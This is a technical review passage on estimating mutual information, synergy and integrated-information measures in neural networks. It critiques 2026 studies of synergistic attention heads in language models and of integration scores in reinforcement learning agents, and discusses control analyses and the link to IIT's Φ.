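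I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

where ψ here is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm, and the angle brackets stand for the average over samples.

The method assumes that the density is roughly constant across each neighbourhood, which works in two dimensions but not in many. If 10,000 points fill a square evenly, a smaller square around one point needs sides 1.7% as long to contain about three of them. For a cube in 20 dimensions the figure is 67%, and in 128 dimensions (64 units at two time steps) it is 94%. A neighbourhood of about three points then spans almost the full range of every variable, so the density is unlikely to be constant across it.

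KSG is therefore a good check on pairs of single units, for which 10,000 samples are plentiful, but a poor choice for whole layers.

### Variational estimators and the log N ceiling

Variational estimators train a neural network to tell real pairs (x, y) from shuffled ones. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), which Mohamed Ishmael Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a function f to make the following expression as large as possible:

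⟨f(x, y)⟩ over real pairs − log ⟨exp f(x, y)⟩ over shuffled pairs

With exact averages, this estimate never exceeds the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information for the best possible f. InfoNCE instead gives the network one x and a batch of candidates for y, and trains it to pick the y that was sampled with x. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 5.5 nats for a batch of 256.

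McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a similar ceiling applies to methods other than InfoNCE. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with at least 99% probability, whatever the distribution. Then for N of at least 50, that number will be at most 2 log N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability, however large the true value is.

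Rare events cause this limit. Mutual information is the KL divergence between real pairs and shuffled pairs, which can be very large if the two never look alike. If, in a second system, an average of one shuffled pair in every N does look like a real one, the divergence is at most log N. But at least a quarter of samples of size N from this second system will contain none of these rare pairs, and those samples will look like samples from the first system. A guaranteed lower bound that holds for both systems therefore cannot be much higher than log N. McAllester and Stratos also identified an error in the original MINE paper, which had claimed that far fewer samples would be enough.

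For 100,000 samples, the ceiling is 28 nats. This is high enough for pairs of units, which rarely share more than a few nats, but it can be too low for whole layers. If 4,096 coordinates each carried 0.1 nats of separate information about the next state, they would carry 410 nats together, and guaranteeing that amount would take about 10⁸⁸ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the limit to a family of measures that replace the KL divergence with other divergences.

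The theorem limits only guarantees that hold for every distribution. It does not apply to formulas that assume Gaussian data or to methods that offer no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose a method without a guarantee, which fits one model to X and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second estimated entropy from the first. The resulting estimate of mutual information can be large, but it can also be too high or too low.

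### Reading information from denoising networks

Recent estimators use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. These models learn a distribution's score function, the gradient of its log-density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. (The term has nothing to do with an integration score.)

The method adds Gaussian noise of variance 2t to the data, gradually increasing t, and trains a network to estimate the clean data from the noisy version. If m(x) is the best estimate of the clean data given a noisy point x, the score function at x is (m(x) − x)/(2t), so a network that removes noise well also provides the score function.

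Now take two distributions, p and q, and add the same noise to both. As t grows, they become indistinguishable and their KL divergence falls to zero. The rate of this fall at each t equals the average squared difference between the two score functions. Adding up the whole fall recovers the original divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ ⟨‖∇ log p_t − ∇ log q_t‖²⟩ dt, for t from 0 to infinity

Here p_t and q_t are the noisy distributions, and the average is over samples from p_t. As a check, suppose p and q are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 and 0. Their score functions differ by 1/(1 + 2t) everywhere, and integrating the square of this difference over t gives ½, which is the correct divergence.

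To estimate the mutual information between X and Y, the analyst adds noise to X and then compares two guesses at the original X, one made from the noisy X alone and one made from the noisy X together with the true Y. The mutual information is zero if Y never changes the guess, and the estimate is higher the more Y changes it.

*TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate transfer entropy and analyses the estimate's error. If the two learned score functions have the same error, the errors cancel. Otherwise, the estimate can be too high or too low. It is therefore not a lower bound, and the log N ceiling doesn't apply, but it isn't guaranteed to be close to the true value.

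### SΩI for O-information

In SΩI, Bounoua and colleagues use denoising to estimate total correlation (TC) and dual total correlation (DTC), whose difference is O-information. For TC, they compare denoising all the variables jointly with denoising each one alone. For DTC, they compare joint denoising with denoising each variable given clean values of all the others.

Ten variables require 21 such denoising functions. One network learns them all, using an extra input that specifies how much noise each variable has. Sharing the network saves training time and may help errors cancel.

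Bounoua and colleagues tested SΩI on simulated systems of 6 or 10 variables with up to 20 dimensions each, or at most 200 numbers per sample. They trained it on 100,000 samples and computed the estimates from another 10,000. SΩI was more accurate than estimators built from separate MINE or InfoNCE models, most clearly in synergistic and high-dimensional systems. With 10,000 training samples the estimates varied more, and with 5,000 they were biased.

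They also stretched the tails of each variable by replacing x with x√|x|, which leaves the true O-information unchanged. SΩI's estimates were then biased when synergy was strong, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for synergy in a neural network.

### DIPHINE for all sixteen atoms

DIPHINE, which Galeano Muñoz and colleagues introduced in June 2026, applies the same idea to ΦID. It is the first neural estimator for all sixteen atoms. The network's input has four blocks, the earlier and later states of each of two parts. A mask marks each block as noisy, clean or missing. Twelve masks are enough to estimate the nine mutual informations between past and future, and the MMI rule and Möbius inversion then give the atoms.

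The tests used linear Gaussian systems, for which the atoms can be calculated exactly. Each test trained the network on 100,000 time points, calculated the mutual informations from another 10,000, and averaged the results over five new datasets. The average error in mutual information was 0.010–0.012 nats with one variable in each part, 0.015–0.018 with three, 0.027–0.033 with five, and 0.058–0.079 with ten (twenty variables in all).

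Errors varied more among the atoms. In the two-variable systems, the average error was about 0.001 nats for Red→Red and between 0.018 and 0.036 nats for Syn→Syn. The Syn→Syn atom in the two-unit network from earlier sections is 0.087 nats, so an error in that range would be 21 to 41% of its value.

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prove that this pattern comes from the inversion. Red→Red depends on the error in one of the nine mutual informations, while Syn→Syn combines the errors in four or six of them, and no other atom combines more. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in Syn→Syn is 2 to 2.4 times that of a single mutual information. The theorem concerns the arithmetic after estimation, so it holds for any estimator that uses the MMI rule. It assumes that the rule never compares two equal mutual informations, which excludes symmetric systems such as the two-unit network.

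Another test compared estimators across seven coupling strengths, again with 100,000 time points. The table gives the range of the average error in mutual information, in nats.

| Estimator | 3 variables per part | 5 variables per part | 10 variables per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIPHINE | 0.017–0.022 | 0.027–0.042 | 0.068–0.109 |
| InfoNCE | 0.012–0.015 | 0.018–0.024 | 0.097–0.171 |
| Nearest-neighbour (KSG) | 0.073–0.119 | 0.221–0.328 | 1.145–1.754 |

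InfoNCE was therefore better for the smaller systems, although the paper states that DIPHINE has the lowest error in every dimension. With five variables per part, the paper reports atom errors of 0.007–0.010 nats for InfoNCE and 0.012–0.019 for DIPHINE, yet it says that DIPHINE estimates the atoms better. With ten per part, DIPHINE had the lowest atom errors, at 0.038–0.044 nats, compared with 0.055–0.063 for InfoNCE and 0.261–0.303 for MINE. DIPHINE also needs one network, while the others need nine.

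The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, the plug-in estimate, which has a bias of only about 0.002 nats, plus some random error, on Gaussian data with twenty variables and 100,000 time points. DIPHINE is meant for data that aren't Gaussian, but its non-Gaussian tests only stretched or squashed each variable of a Gaussian system separately, which a rank transform would undo. Stretching the tails barely affected DIPHINE's accuracy, while squashing each variable into the range from 0 to 1 increased the error. None of these tests contains the kind of dependence that would justify using a neural estimator, so DIPHINE's accuracy on such data is unknown.

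### How far these tests are from a language model

The largest published tests used 20 variables for DIPHINE, 70 for TENDE and 200 for SΩI, far fewer than the 8,192 numbers per sample needed for a time-delayed measure of a single Llama 3.1 8B layer. DIPHINE's error was already growing steadily between 2 and 20 variables.

An analyst of a language model therefore has to work with a much smaller table of pairs of units or a few components from each part. For pairs, the Gaussian formula on ranked data is fast and has almost no bias, and comparing it with KSG can show whether it misses nonlinear dependence. For 10 to 20 components per part, a bias-corrected Gaussian estimate is a good starting point. With tens of thousands of samples or more, a diffusion estimator can provide a second estimate for comparison. No estimator can fix a measure whose true value is infinite, which happens when the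 recorded past fully determines a continuous future.

### Testing an estimator on simulated data

Published accuracy figures apply to the systems in the publication. To find the error for a particular network, an analyst can simulate data with a known answer and the same size and shape as the real table:

1. Fit a linear model to the activations, with next state = A × last state + noise, where the noise has covariance V. If any eigenvalue of A has a size of 1 or more, scale A down until the model is stable.
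2. Solve Σ = AΣAᵀ + V for the covariance Σ of the simulated states. The lagged covariance is AΣ, and together they give the exact value of every Gaussian measure.
3. Simulate as many runs as in the real data, with the same lengths, the same number of units and the same lag.
4. Put the simulated data through the whole analysis, including any dimension reduction and any search for the best division. Testing the estimator alone would miss errors from the other steps.
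5. Repeat this about a hundred times and record both the average error and the spread.
6. Remove every connection and noise correlation between two parts, and run the test again. Any integration across that division is now an error.

This test covers only Gaussian data. Applying x√|x| to each unit gives the data heavy tails without changing the true mutual informations, so the analyst can check how heavy tails affect the estimates. Checking for dependence that covariances miss requires a system like one in the *TENDE* tests, where one variable influences another only when the second variable's previous value is above a threshold. If the threshold is zero and the correlation is 0.9 when the influence is present, the true transfer entropy is −¼ log(1 − 0.9²) = 0.42 nats. The Gaussian formula gives 0.11 nats, and ranking the data first doesn't help, because each variable is already Gaussian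 on its own.

Two further checks, which Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also used for transfer entropy, show how adding dimensions affects an estimator's accuracy. Adding units of pure noise should leave the estimate unchanged, and combining independent copies of the system should multiply it by the number of copies. These rules hold for mutual information, transfer entropy, total correlation and MMI atoms, as long as the analyst divides every copy between the parts in the same way. In the *TENDE* tests, another neural estimator returned negative transfer entropies when enough noise units were added, although the true value is never negative.

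Finally, the analyst can recompute the real score from half of the runs. If it changes by more than the random spread in the simulations, the sample is too small. The simulated errors also limit which differences count as findings. If the analysis misses known answers by 0.05 nats in either direction, a difference of 0.02 nats between two checkpoints is not evidence that training changed anything.

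## What the measures have found in trained networks, and the controls that test them

Researchers applied these measures to trained networks in five studies from 2026. Two cover language models, two cover agents that act in simulated worlds, and one covers a recurrent network that predicts time series. All five compare each time step with the next. The researchers found clear patterns, but some could also arise in networks whose units change slowly and never interact.

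### A synergistic core in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy between attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and between experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. They used 60 prompts, ten from each of six task categories. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt, and they recorded the norm of every head's output at every token, so one response gives 99 pairs of successive steps.

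For each pair of heads, they calculated the Syn→Syn and Red→Red atoms using public ΦID code from Mediano and colleagues. They averaged each atom over the prompts, then over all pairs that include a given head. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and scored each head by the difference between its two ranks. The study's methods section gives an older formula for redundancy, but *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which shares an author with the study, describes the calculation as using the MMI rule.

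The most synergistic heads were mainly in the middle layers, and the most redundant were in the early and late layers. The average score per layer therefore formed an inverted U in every model family tested. In checkpoints of Pythia-1B, copies of the model saved throughout training, this shape was absent at first and emerged gradually.

Ranks show the order of the heads but not the size of the differences between them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so a model with tiny differences between layers could produce as tall a curve as one with large differences. Publishing the atoms in nats would show how large the differences are.

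### Could independent heads produce the same ranking?

Under the MMI rule, if two units never interact, their Red→Red atom is zero and their Syn→Syn atom is twice the smaller of the amounts of information each carries about its own future. If all the heads in a model were independent, each head's average synergy would therefore depend only on how well it and the other heads predict their own futures, and a head that predicts its own future better would never rank below one that does so less well.

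Suppose half of a model's heads are in the middle layers and have a correlation of 0.8 with their own next values, while the other half are in the outer layers and have a correlation of 0.4. With many heads, the average Syn→Syn atom is about 0.60 nats for a middle head and 0.17 for an outer one. The model would appear to have a "synergistic core" even though no head affects or resembles any other. Sampling error would increase this difference, because mutual information estimates from short recordings are inflated most for heads that change slowly.

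Cagnetta and Acevedo's results give some evidence about whether real heads behave this way. They found that correlations between activations at different positions last longer in deeper layers, partly because of each text's average activation. When they shuffled the token positions within each text in Gemma 2 2B, the correlation stopped falling with distance and stayed at a plateau, which was higher in deeper layers. Subtracting each text's average removed the plateau. Calculating a covariance within one response also subtracts the average, so the plateau shouldn't affect atoms calculated separately for each response.

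The correlations that remain after this subtraction rise through the first half of the network and then level off. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured whole activation vectors, whose persistence may differ from that of head norms. If head norms do follow the same profile, self-prediction could explain why synergy scores rise from the early layers to the middle ones, but not why they fall again in the late layers. That fall may reflect real redundancy, since heads near the output could all be responding to the token the model is about to produce.

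Other results in the study don't rule out independent heads either. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated the synergy values as links in a network and found that it had high global efficiency, meaning short paths between heads. The redundancy network was more modular, meaning it split more cleanly into groups. Independent heads would give a similar contrast, because their strongest synergy links would all join the most self-predicting heads to one another, forming one dense cluster instead of several modules.

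The Pythia result also fits this explanation, because training could make head norms more persistent in the middle layers without making the heads interact more.

Two easy tests could help show whether the inverted U depends on interaction between heads. The first is to calculate Φ_R, which is zero for independent heads, from the same sixteen atoms. The second is to pair one head's recording from one response with another head's recording from a different response, then repeat the ranking. These pairs cannot interact, but each head keeps its own persistence. If the inverted U still appears, interaction between heads isn't needed to explain it.

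### What happened when researchers disabled or trained those heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also disabled heads in order from most to least synergistic, which gives stronger evidence that the ranking identifies something important. They measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, using the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and altered models. Both models received the tokens that the original had generated, so early errors could not accumulate. Disabling heads in synergistic order changed the predictions more than disabling them in random order, which they repeated five times. The same was true for DeepSeek's experts.

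In a second test, they added Gaussian noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while a random set is spread over the whole network. The comparison could therefore show that middle layers matter more for these tasks, regardless of the heads' synergy. It isn't obvious that they do, since researchers in several earlier studies removed middle layers with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues discuss these studies and suggest that their tests did not require enough integration of information. A random set with the same number of heads from each layer would separate the effect of synergy from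 the effect of depth.

Each run of the training experiment updated only half of the attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, chosen as the most synergistic, the most redundant or at random. Each condition had five runs of 5,000 reinforcement learning steps, in which the model generates answers and learns from whether they are right. Training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Its lead was about 1.4 standard deviations over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half, measured by Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples.

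With five runs per condition, an effect of 1.4 gives a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, which is weak evidence. An effect of 5.0 is very unlikely to be chance, but it comes from comparing runs that trained mostly middle layers with runs that trained mostly outer ones, so it has the same problem with depth. They also reported each run's best checkpoint between steps 2,500 and 5,000, chosen by its score on the benchmark itself, which favours conditions whose accuracy fluctuates more.

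The three conditions did not differ significantly under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, which supervised training encourages and which could use any part of the network. But with so few runs, there could be an effect that didn't reach significance. A direct test of whether the training method matters would compare the size of the effect under the two methods.

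They acknowledge that they left out the MLPs, that reducing a head's vector to its norm discards much of what the vector contains, and that they had the resources to test only fine-tuning, not training from scratch. They also want to replace their own prompts with larger standard benchmarks.

### The same atoms during mathematical reasoning

Zhang and colleagues used the same two atoms to study how models solve GSM8K problems. They standardised the norm of each head's output, used a lag of one token, and calculated the atoms with the Gaussian estimator and the MMI rule. A head's score was its average Syn→Syn atom minus its average Red→Red atom. They call high-scoring heads "composition-oriented" and low-scoring ones "preservation-oriented".

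In Qwen3-8B-Base, the highest scores were again in the middle layers. Four other models showed roughly the same pattern, but the high-scoring region was closer to the early layers in Qwen3-4B-Base and wider in Qwen3-14B-Base. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that the region lies away from the outermost layers.

They then disabled heads in Gemma3-12B-IT, leaving the first and last layers intact. Accuracy on GSM8K fell most when they started with composition-oriented heads, less with randomly chosen heads, and least when they started with preservation-oriented heads. Excluding those two layers makes the comparison fairer, but the groups can still differ in depth across the remaining layers.

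Their evidence that the middle layers handle abstract rules doesn't depend on ΦID. They wrote sequences that follow the same pattern in two vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A simple classifier, trained on one vocabulary and tested on the other, identified the pattern best from what the middle layers add to the residual stream. A second classifier was less accurate at identifying the last visible word at those depths. This is good evidence that the middle layers represent patterns independently of particular words, but a single layer can do that whether or not its heads have high synergy with other heads.

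The study extends the earlier result to longer responses and a different kind of task, but it doesn't test the measure independently, because it uses the same norms, atoms and redundancy rule. Independent heads with persistent norms would score as composition-oriented here too. Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis covers only pairs of heads, that the tasks are mathematical and symbolic, and that disabling heads doesn't reveal which algorithm the heads carry out. They don't claim that language models and brains are equivalent.

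### Scores that predict an agent's final reward

Pigozzi and Levin studied reinforcement learning agents in tasks that ranged from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They trained agents with and without memory using two learning algorithms per environment, and repeated each combination ten times. Testing every agent at 21 points in training, over ten episodes each time, gave 50,400 episodes. (The paper gives an interval of 5,000 steps between checkpoints, but 21 checkpoints over a million steps implies about 50,000.)

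They gave each of the 64 latent dimensions a roughly Gaussian distribution before dividing and averaging them as described earlier. Their score adds what the whole predicts about its parts' futures to what it predicts about its own future, which is the sum of the atoms Syn→Red, Syn→Un₁, Syn→Un₂ and Syn→Syn. They call the result "causal emergence", a term for cases where a whole predicts the future better than its parts do. They also write it as Φ with a superscript r, although Φ_R includes five more atoms. The difference matters because under the MMI rule these four atoms sum to ψ, which can be large for two halves that never interact, whereas Φ_R is zero for such halves.

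Pigozzi and Levin's main result is that, in all six environments, the score's path over the first 20% of training predicted agents' final reward better than any of five simpler measures used alone. They summarised the path with descriptors such as its trend, range and number of peaks, then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict each agent's final reward from these descriptors. The simpler measures were entropy, mutual information, autocorrelation, effective dimension and the size of the activations.

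Combining the simpler measures mostly removed the advantage. The combination predicted final reward better than causal emergence in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the combination improved predictions in three environments and made no significant difference in the other three. Causal emergence therefore seems to contain some extra information about final reward, but most of its predictive value is available from the simpler measures.

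The comparison leaves out the most obvious predictor, the reward the agent has already earned during the first 20% of training. If one algorithm earns more reward and also leaves a recognisable pattern in the latent vectors, the forest can predict reward by detecting which algorithm was used. Testing predictions separately within each combination of algorithm and architecture would rule this out, but with very little data, since each environment has only 40 runs, ten per combination.

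Pigozzi and Levin also argue that causal emergence captures something new, because it rarely correlated with any of the simpler measures within a run. At most 6% of runs showed a correlation with p below 0.05, and for most measures and environments the figure was close to zero. But unrelated quantities should pass that threshold about 5% of the time by chance. A strict correction for multiple tests could explain the near-zero figures, but otherwise there may be a problem with the test.

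A further analysis measured how closely the score's path followed the direction associated with higher reward, on a scale from −1 (the opposite direction) to 1 (the same direction). The result was 0.99 for the pendulum, 1.00 for a lunar lander, 0.86 for a two-legged walker, 0.35 and 0.49 for two more complex bodies, and −0.95 for Crafter. From one step to the next, it was close to zero in all of them. Random projections gave significantly lower values, but the simpler measures did not differ significantly from causal emergence, so alignment with reward is not specific to integration.

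### Higher scores before training

Pae tested an agent that receives no reward. It moves around a 15-by-9 grid and learns to predict its next observation, which is noisier in some zones than in others. The agent has a fast latent vector, z, with 16 dimensions, and a slow, recurrent one, g, with 12. Pae trained 30 agents from different random starting weights and recorded ten episodes from each, using 420 steps per episode after a warm-up period.

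Pae's score sums all nine atoms in Φ_R and takes the median over time. It averaged 1.42 nats for g and 0.011 for z. Shuffling the time steps of g within each episode lowered its score to 0.009. Pae acknowledges that the difference between g and z is partly predictable, because only g has recurrent memory.

More surprisingly, untrained agents with the same architecture and random weights had a mean g of 2.98, about twice that of trained agents. Pae's statistical tests treat the 300 episodes in each group as independent, although they come from only 30 agents. But the difference is about two standard deviations, so it would be convincing even if all ten episodes from each agent gave the same score.

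Pae then divided the nine atoms into three groups:

| Group | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Whole to whole (Syn→Syn) | −0.51 | +0.12 |
| Whole to parts (the other three atoms that start from synergy) | 3.41 | 1.22 |
| Contributions from the parts (the remaining five atoms) | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Training changed the sign of the first group and reduced the second by almost two-thirds. When Pae reversed the noise levels of the zones partway through an episode, the Syn→Syn atom hardly changed in trained agents but rose by 0.51 nats in untrained ones. Pae concludes that learning reorganises the atoms instead of increasing their total.

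That interpretation needs more support. Training may have changed how noisy or predictable g is, which would affect every atom. It may also have changed which dimensions the Fiedler vector puts in each half, or how much they cancel when the analysis averages them. Pae lists baselines with matched variance and autocorrelation as ongoing work, and says the present design can't separate the effects of this particular architecture from those of learned recurrence in general.

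### Whether the two agent studies conflict

The two studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict, even though Pae describes the earlier agent study as finding that the score grows with training.

| | Pigozzi and Levin | Pae |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Six environments with rewards | One grid world without rewards |
| Units | 64 latent dimensions, with or without memory | 12 dimensions of a recurrent latent vector |
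| Atoms in the score | Four, all starting from synergy | Nine, as in Φ_R |
| Comparison | Runs that end with different rewards | Trained and untrained agents |
| Main result | Early scores predict final reward | Untrained agents score higher |

A score can fall during training and still predict which agents will do best, for example if the agents whose scores fall fastest earn the most reward. The alignment values don't establish that the score grows either, because they describe a path through a summary of eight descriptors. The size of the score is only part of that summary, which also includes the score's variability and number of peaks.

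The choice of atoms doesn't explain the difference. If Pae had summed only the four atoms that start from synergy, the average score would still have fallen by more than half, from 2.90 nats for untrained agents to 1.34 for trained ones. Differences in the task, the training objective or the latent vector are more plausible explanations.

The two results are compatible. Together they show that a high score doesn't indicate that an agent has learned more, since random weights can produce a higher score than trained ones. Researchers who want to use the score to track learning need to show that it does so for their architecture and task.

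### Emergence in a learned bottleneck

*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) studies a network that predicts the next step of a ten-dimensional time series. The data come from three-dimensional systems, such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor, randomly rotated into ten dimensions. The network has 500 recurrent neurons with fixed weights, followed by a trained bottleneck layer and a linear output. It could predict new rotations and three systems absent from training. A version without the bottleneck fitted the training data but failed on both the new rotations and the new systems.

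They reduced the bottleneck's activity to three principal components, V, and compared how well V predicts its own next state with how well each recurrent neuron Yᵢ predicts it:

Ψ = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) − Σᵢ I(Yᵢ,t;V_{t+1})

This Ψ is different from the integrated synergy ψ described earlier. Ψ needs no redundancy rule and no search for a way to divide the system, so it works for large systems. A positive value establishes causal emergence under the definition Ψ is based on, but a negative value is inconclusive because the sum counts shared information once for every neuron that carries it.

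With 500 neurons, that can easily dominate the result. If each neuron carries 0.05 nats about the next value of V, the sum is 25 nats. Even if V has three independent components, each with a correlation of 0.99 with its own next value, V carries only 5.9 nats about its future, so Ψ is about −19. Lowering each neuron's information by 10% would raise Ψ by 2.5 nats, even if only redundancy had changed.

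Rajpal and Goodman know that Ψ can be negative in large systems and use it only to compare networks. Over 100 rounds of training, Ψ first fell and then rose above its starting level, while the prediction error fell steadily. Ψ was also higher for harder tasks. They divided each value by the absolute value of Ψ after the first round, so their curves show the sign of Ψ but not its size in nats.

The recurrent weights never change, so training affects Ψ only by changing what the bottleneck reads from the neurons. The later rise in Ψ could mean that the bottleneck learned to combine many neurons, as the paper suggests, or that it moved away from signals that many neurons duplicate. Calculating Ψ for many random three-dimensional readouts of the same neurons would be a useful control.

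They also examined the two terms of Ψ separately. Networks whose V predicted itself better had lower prediction errors, as expected, since they were trained to predict the next step. The sum for individual neurons was also associated with lower errors when considered alone, and this association reversed only in a model that included both terms. Such a reversal can be real, but it can also be unstable when two predictors rise and fall together.

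A similar dip and rise appeared in recordings from eight rats learning a maze over eight sessions. Rajpal and Goodman say it is still unclear whether generalisation requires an emergent representation. One could test this by preventing Ψ from rising during training and checking whether the network still generalises.

### Which controls the studies used

The table lists the controls reported for each study. "Surrogates" are artificial or rearranged data that keep some properties of the recordings and remove others.

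| Study | Time shuffle | Untrained network | Matched surrogates | Simpler predictors | Random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pigozzi and Levin | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pae | Yes | Yes | Planned | No | No |
| Rajpal and Goodman | No | First round of training as reference | No | No | No |

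None of them used matched surrogates, which would be the most direct test of whether persistence alone explains a score.

### Shuffling time

Shuffling the time steps, with the same order for every unit, keeps each unit's distribution and the correlations between units at the same time step, but removes any relation between one step and the next. If a score stays high after shuffling, it comes from the static distribution or from sampling error. In Pae's results, shuffling reduced the score from 1.42 to 0.009 nats, which rules out both as the main explanation.

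The shuffling test can't distinguish integration from slow change. Shuffling would also remove almost all of the Syn→Syn atom that MMI assigns to two independent, slowly changing units. A time-based measure must fall sharply after shuffling, but that fall doesn't show that the parts interact.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Measuring an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a score exists before learning. The Pythia checkpoints make it unlikely that the transformer architecture alone produces the inverted U. In Pae's agent, random weights alone produced a high score.

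The trained and untrained networks should receive the same inputs, which means running every checkpoint on the same text or replaying the same observations to every agent. Otherwise, differences in their activations may come from the inputs, because an untrained language model generates nearly random text and an untrained agent moves differently and so observes different things. Even with the same inputs, training changes many properties at once, including the size, persistence and noise of the activations, so the comparison can't show which one changed the score.

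### Matching autocorrelation, covariance or total information

Surrogates can isolate one property at a time. Which kind an analyst needs depends on the alternative explanation:

- **Persistence.** Combine units from different runs, or shift each unit's recording by a different large number of steps. Each unit keeps its own autocorrelation but loses its relation to the others. In the two-unit network from earlier sections, this would raise the Syn→Syn atom but lower Φ_R to zero, which would immediately expose the problem with Syn→Syn.
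- **Persistence and common input.** Fit a model that predicts each part only from its own past but allows the prediction errors to be correlated. Simulate data from it and recompute the score. If the simulated score matches the real one, there is no need to assume that either part influences the other.
- **Nonlinear dependence.** Break the recordings into waves of different frequencies and shift the timing of each wave at random, using the same shifts for all units. This keeps every covariance, at every lag, and removes other structure. It is useless for testing a Gaussian measure, which depends only on those covariances and will therefore barely change.

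A fourth method matches the total information. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing only the level of noise can switch a system from mostly synergy to mostly redundancy. In the paper's example, a target is half the sum of two sources plus noise. The sources each have variance 20 and a covariance of 10. With a noise variance of 1, the sources carry 1.39 nats about the target, and 56% of this is synergy under MMI. With a noise variance of 100, they carry 0.07 nats, and only 26% is synergy.

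Dividing synergy by total information doesn't solve the problem, because the atoms grow at different rates as the total increases. Among 10,000 random Gaussian systems, unique information usually dominated when the total was 1 nat, and synergy dominated when it was 3. A layer or checkpoint may therefore look more synergistic only because its activations are more predictable.

Liardi and colleagues generate many random systems and adjust the noise in each until its total information matches that of the real system. They then report the real system's synergy as a percentile of the synergy values in the random systems. They also provide a version for time series, which could help compare trained and untrained agents.

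This control doesn't fix the redundancy rule. Under MMI, two independent, equally predictable units would probably still get a high percentile for Syn→Syn, so analysts also need the persistence surrogates.

### Simpler predictors

If an integration measure predicts reward, accuracy or damage, a simpler quantity such as variance, autocorrelation, activation size or effective rank may predict the same outcome just as well. The results for reinforcement learning agents show that the fairest comparison uses all of these simpler quantities together. The analyst can then add the integration measure and test whether predictions improve on held-out runs.

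For language models, a researcher could rank heads in three other ways: by the correlation between each head's current and next norms, by average norm, and by distance from the middle layer. If disabling heads in one of these orders does as much damage as disabling them in order of synergy, the synergy ranking is still useful for finding important heads, but there is no reason to think synergy makes them important.

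An integration measure that passes this test contains information that the chosen predictors don't. It could still reflect a simple property that the analyst left out. For agents, early reward is an important example because it is easy to record and closely related to the outcome.

### Ablating random units

Disabling an equal number of random units tests whether any damage of that size would have the same effect. In both language-model studies it did not, which is good evidence that the synergy ranking finds heads that matter more than average.

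To attribute the damage to synergy, the analyst should compare the selected heads with random heads that match them in depth and output size. Disabling a head that adds a large vector to the residual stream usually causes more disruption, whether or not that head combines information with others. The analyst can draw a few hundred matched sets, disable each one, and count how often the damage is as great as that from the synergistic set. The five random orders used in the first study are enough to reveal a large difference, but they only roughly show how much the damage varies.

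Matched ablation can also test whether the heads in a high-synergy pair are related as claimed, and not only whether they are important, by comparing the effects of disabling each head alone with the effect of disabling both. If two heads provide information only in combination, disabling either one should remove most of the benefit, so disabling both should do less damage than the sum of the two separate effects. If the heads are redundant, disabling one should do little damage, and disabling both should do more than the sum.

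## Whether the measures say anything about IIT's Φ

The controls above help show whether a score reflects interaction inside a network, but not whether it rises and falls with φ or Φ. A measure can describe a network's statistics accurately and still have little connection to either quantity.

### What each difference can change

The measures use the states that a network happens to visit, whereas IIT requires an experimenter to set every possible state. Suppose two binary units alternate between both on and both off. If each unit inverts its own last state, the two never interact and φ is zero. If each inverts the other's last state, they are equivalent to the perfect copying pair, with a φ of 2 by the 2023 formula. Both cases produce the same recording, so any measure computed from it has the same value in both. Whole-minus-sum Φ, for example, is −0.69 nats. Setting one unit on and the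 other off, a state the pair never reaches by itself, would distinguish the two cases in one step.

The measures also depend on how often each state occurs. Suppose one unit copies another with 90% reliability. If the source is on half the time, its last state carries 0.37 nats of information about the target. If the prompts keep the source on 99% of the time, its last state carries only 0.02 nats, although the connection is the same. IIT treats all prior states as equally likely, so the choice of prompts can affect φ only through the current state.

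A measure also describes a whole recording, while φ and Φ are defined for one state at one moment. In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) calculated exact values for small binary networks, state by state. Their fitted line gives an average Φ of about 0.36 for a network whose highest Φ is 1, so one number per network leaves out a lot of variation between states.

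Under IIT, only the set of units with the highest φ among overlapping sets counts as a system. The studies of attention heads instead average a score over every pair that includes a given head. Those pairs all overlap, so at most one of them could be a system under IIT. Analysts also usually compute a measure at a single grain, and the ranking of two networks could easily reverse at another.

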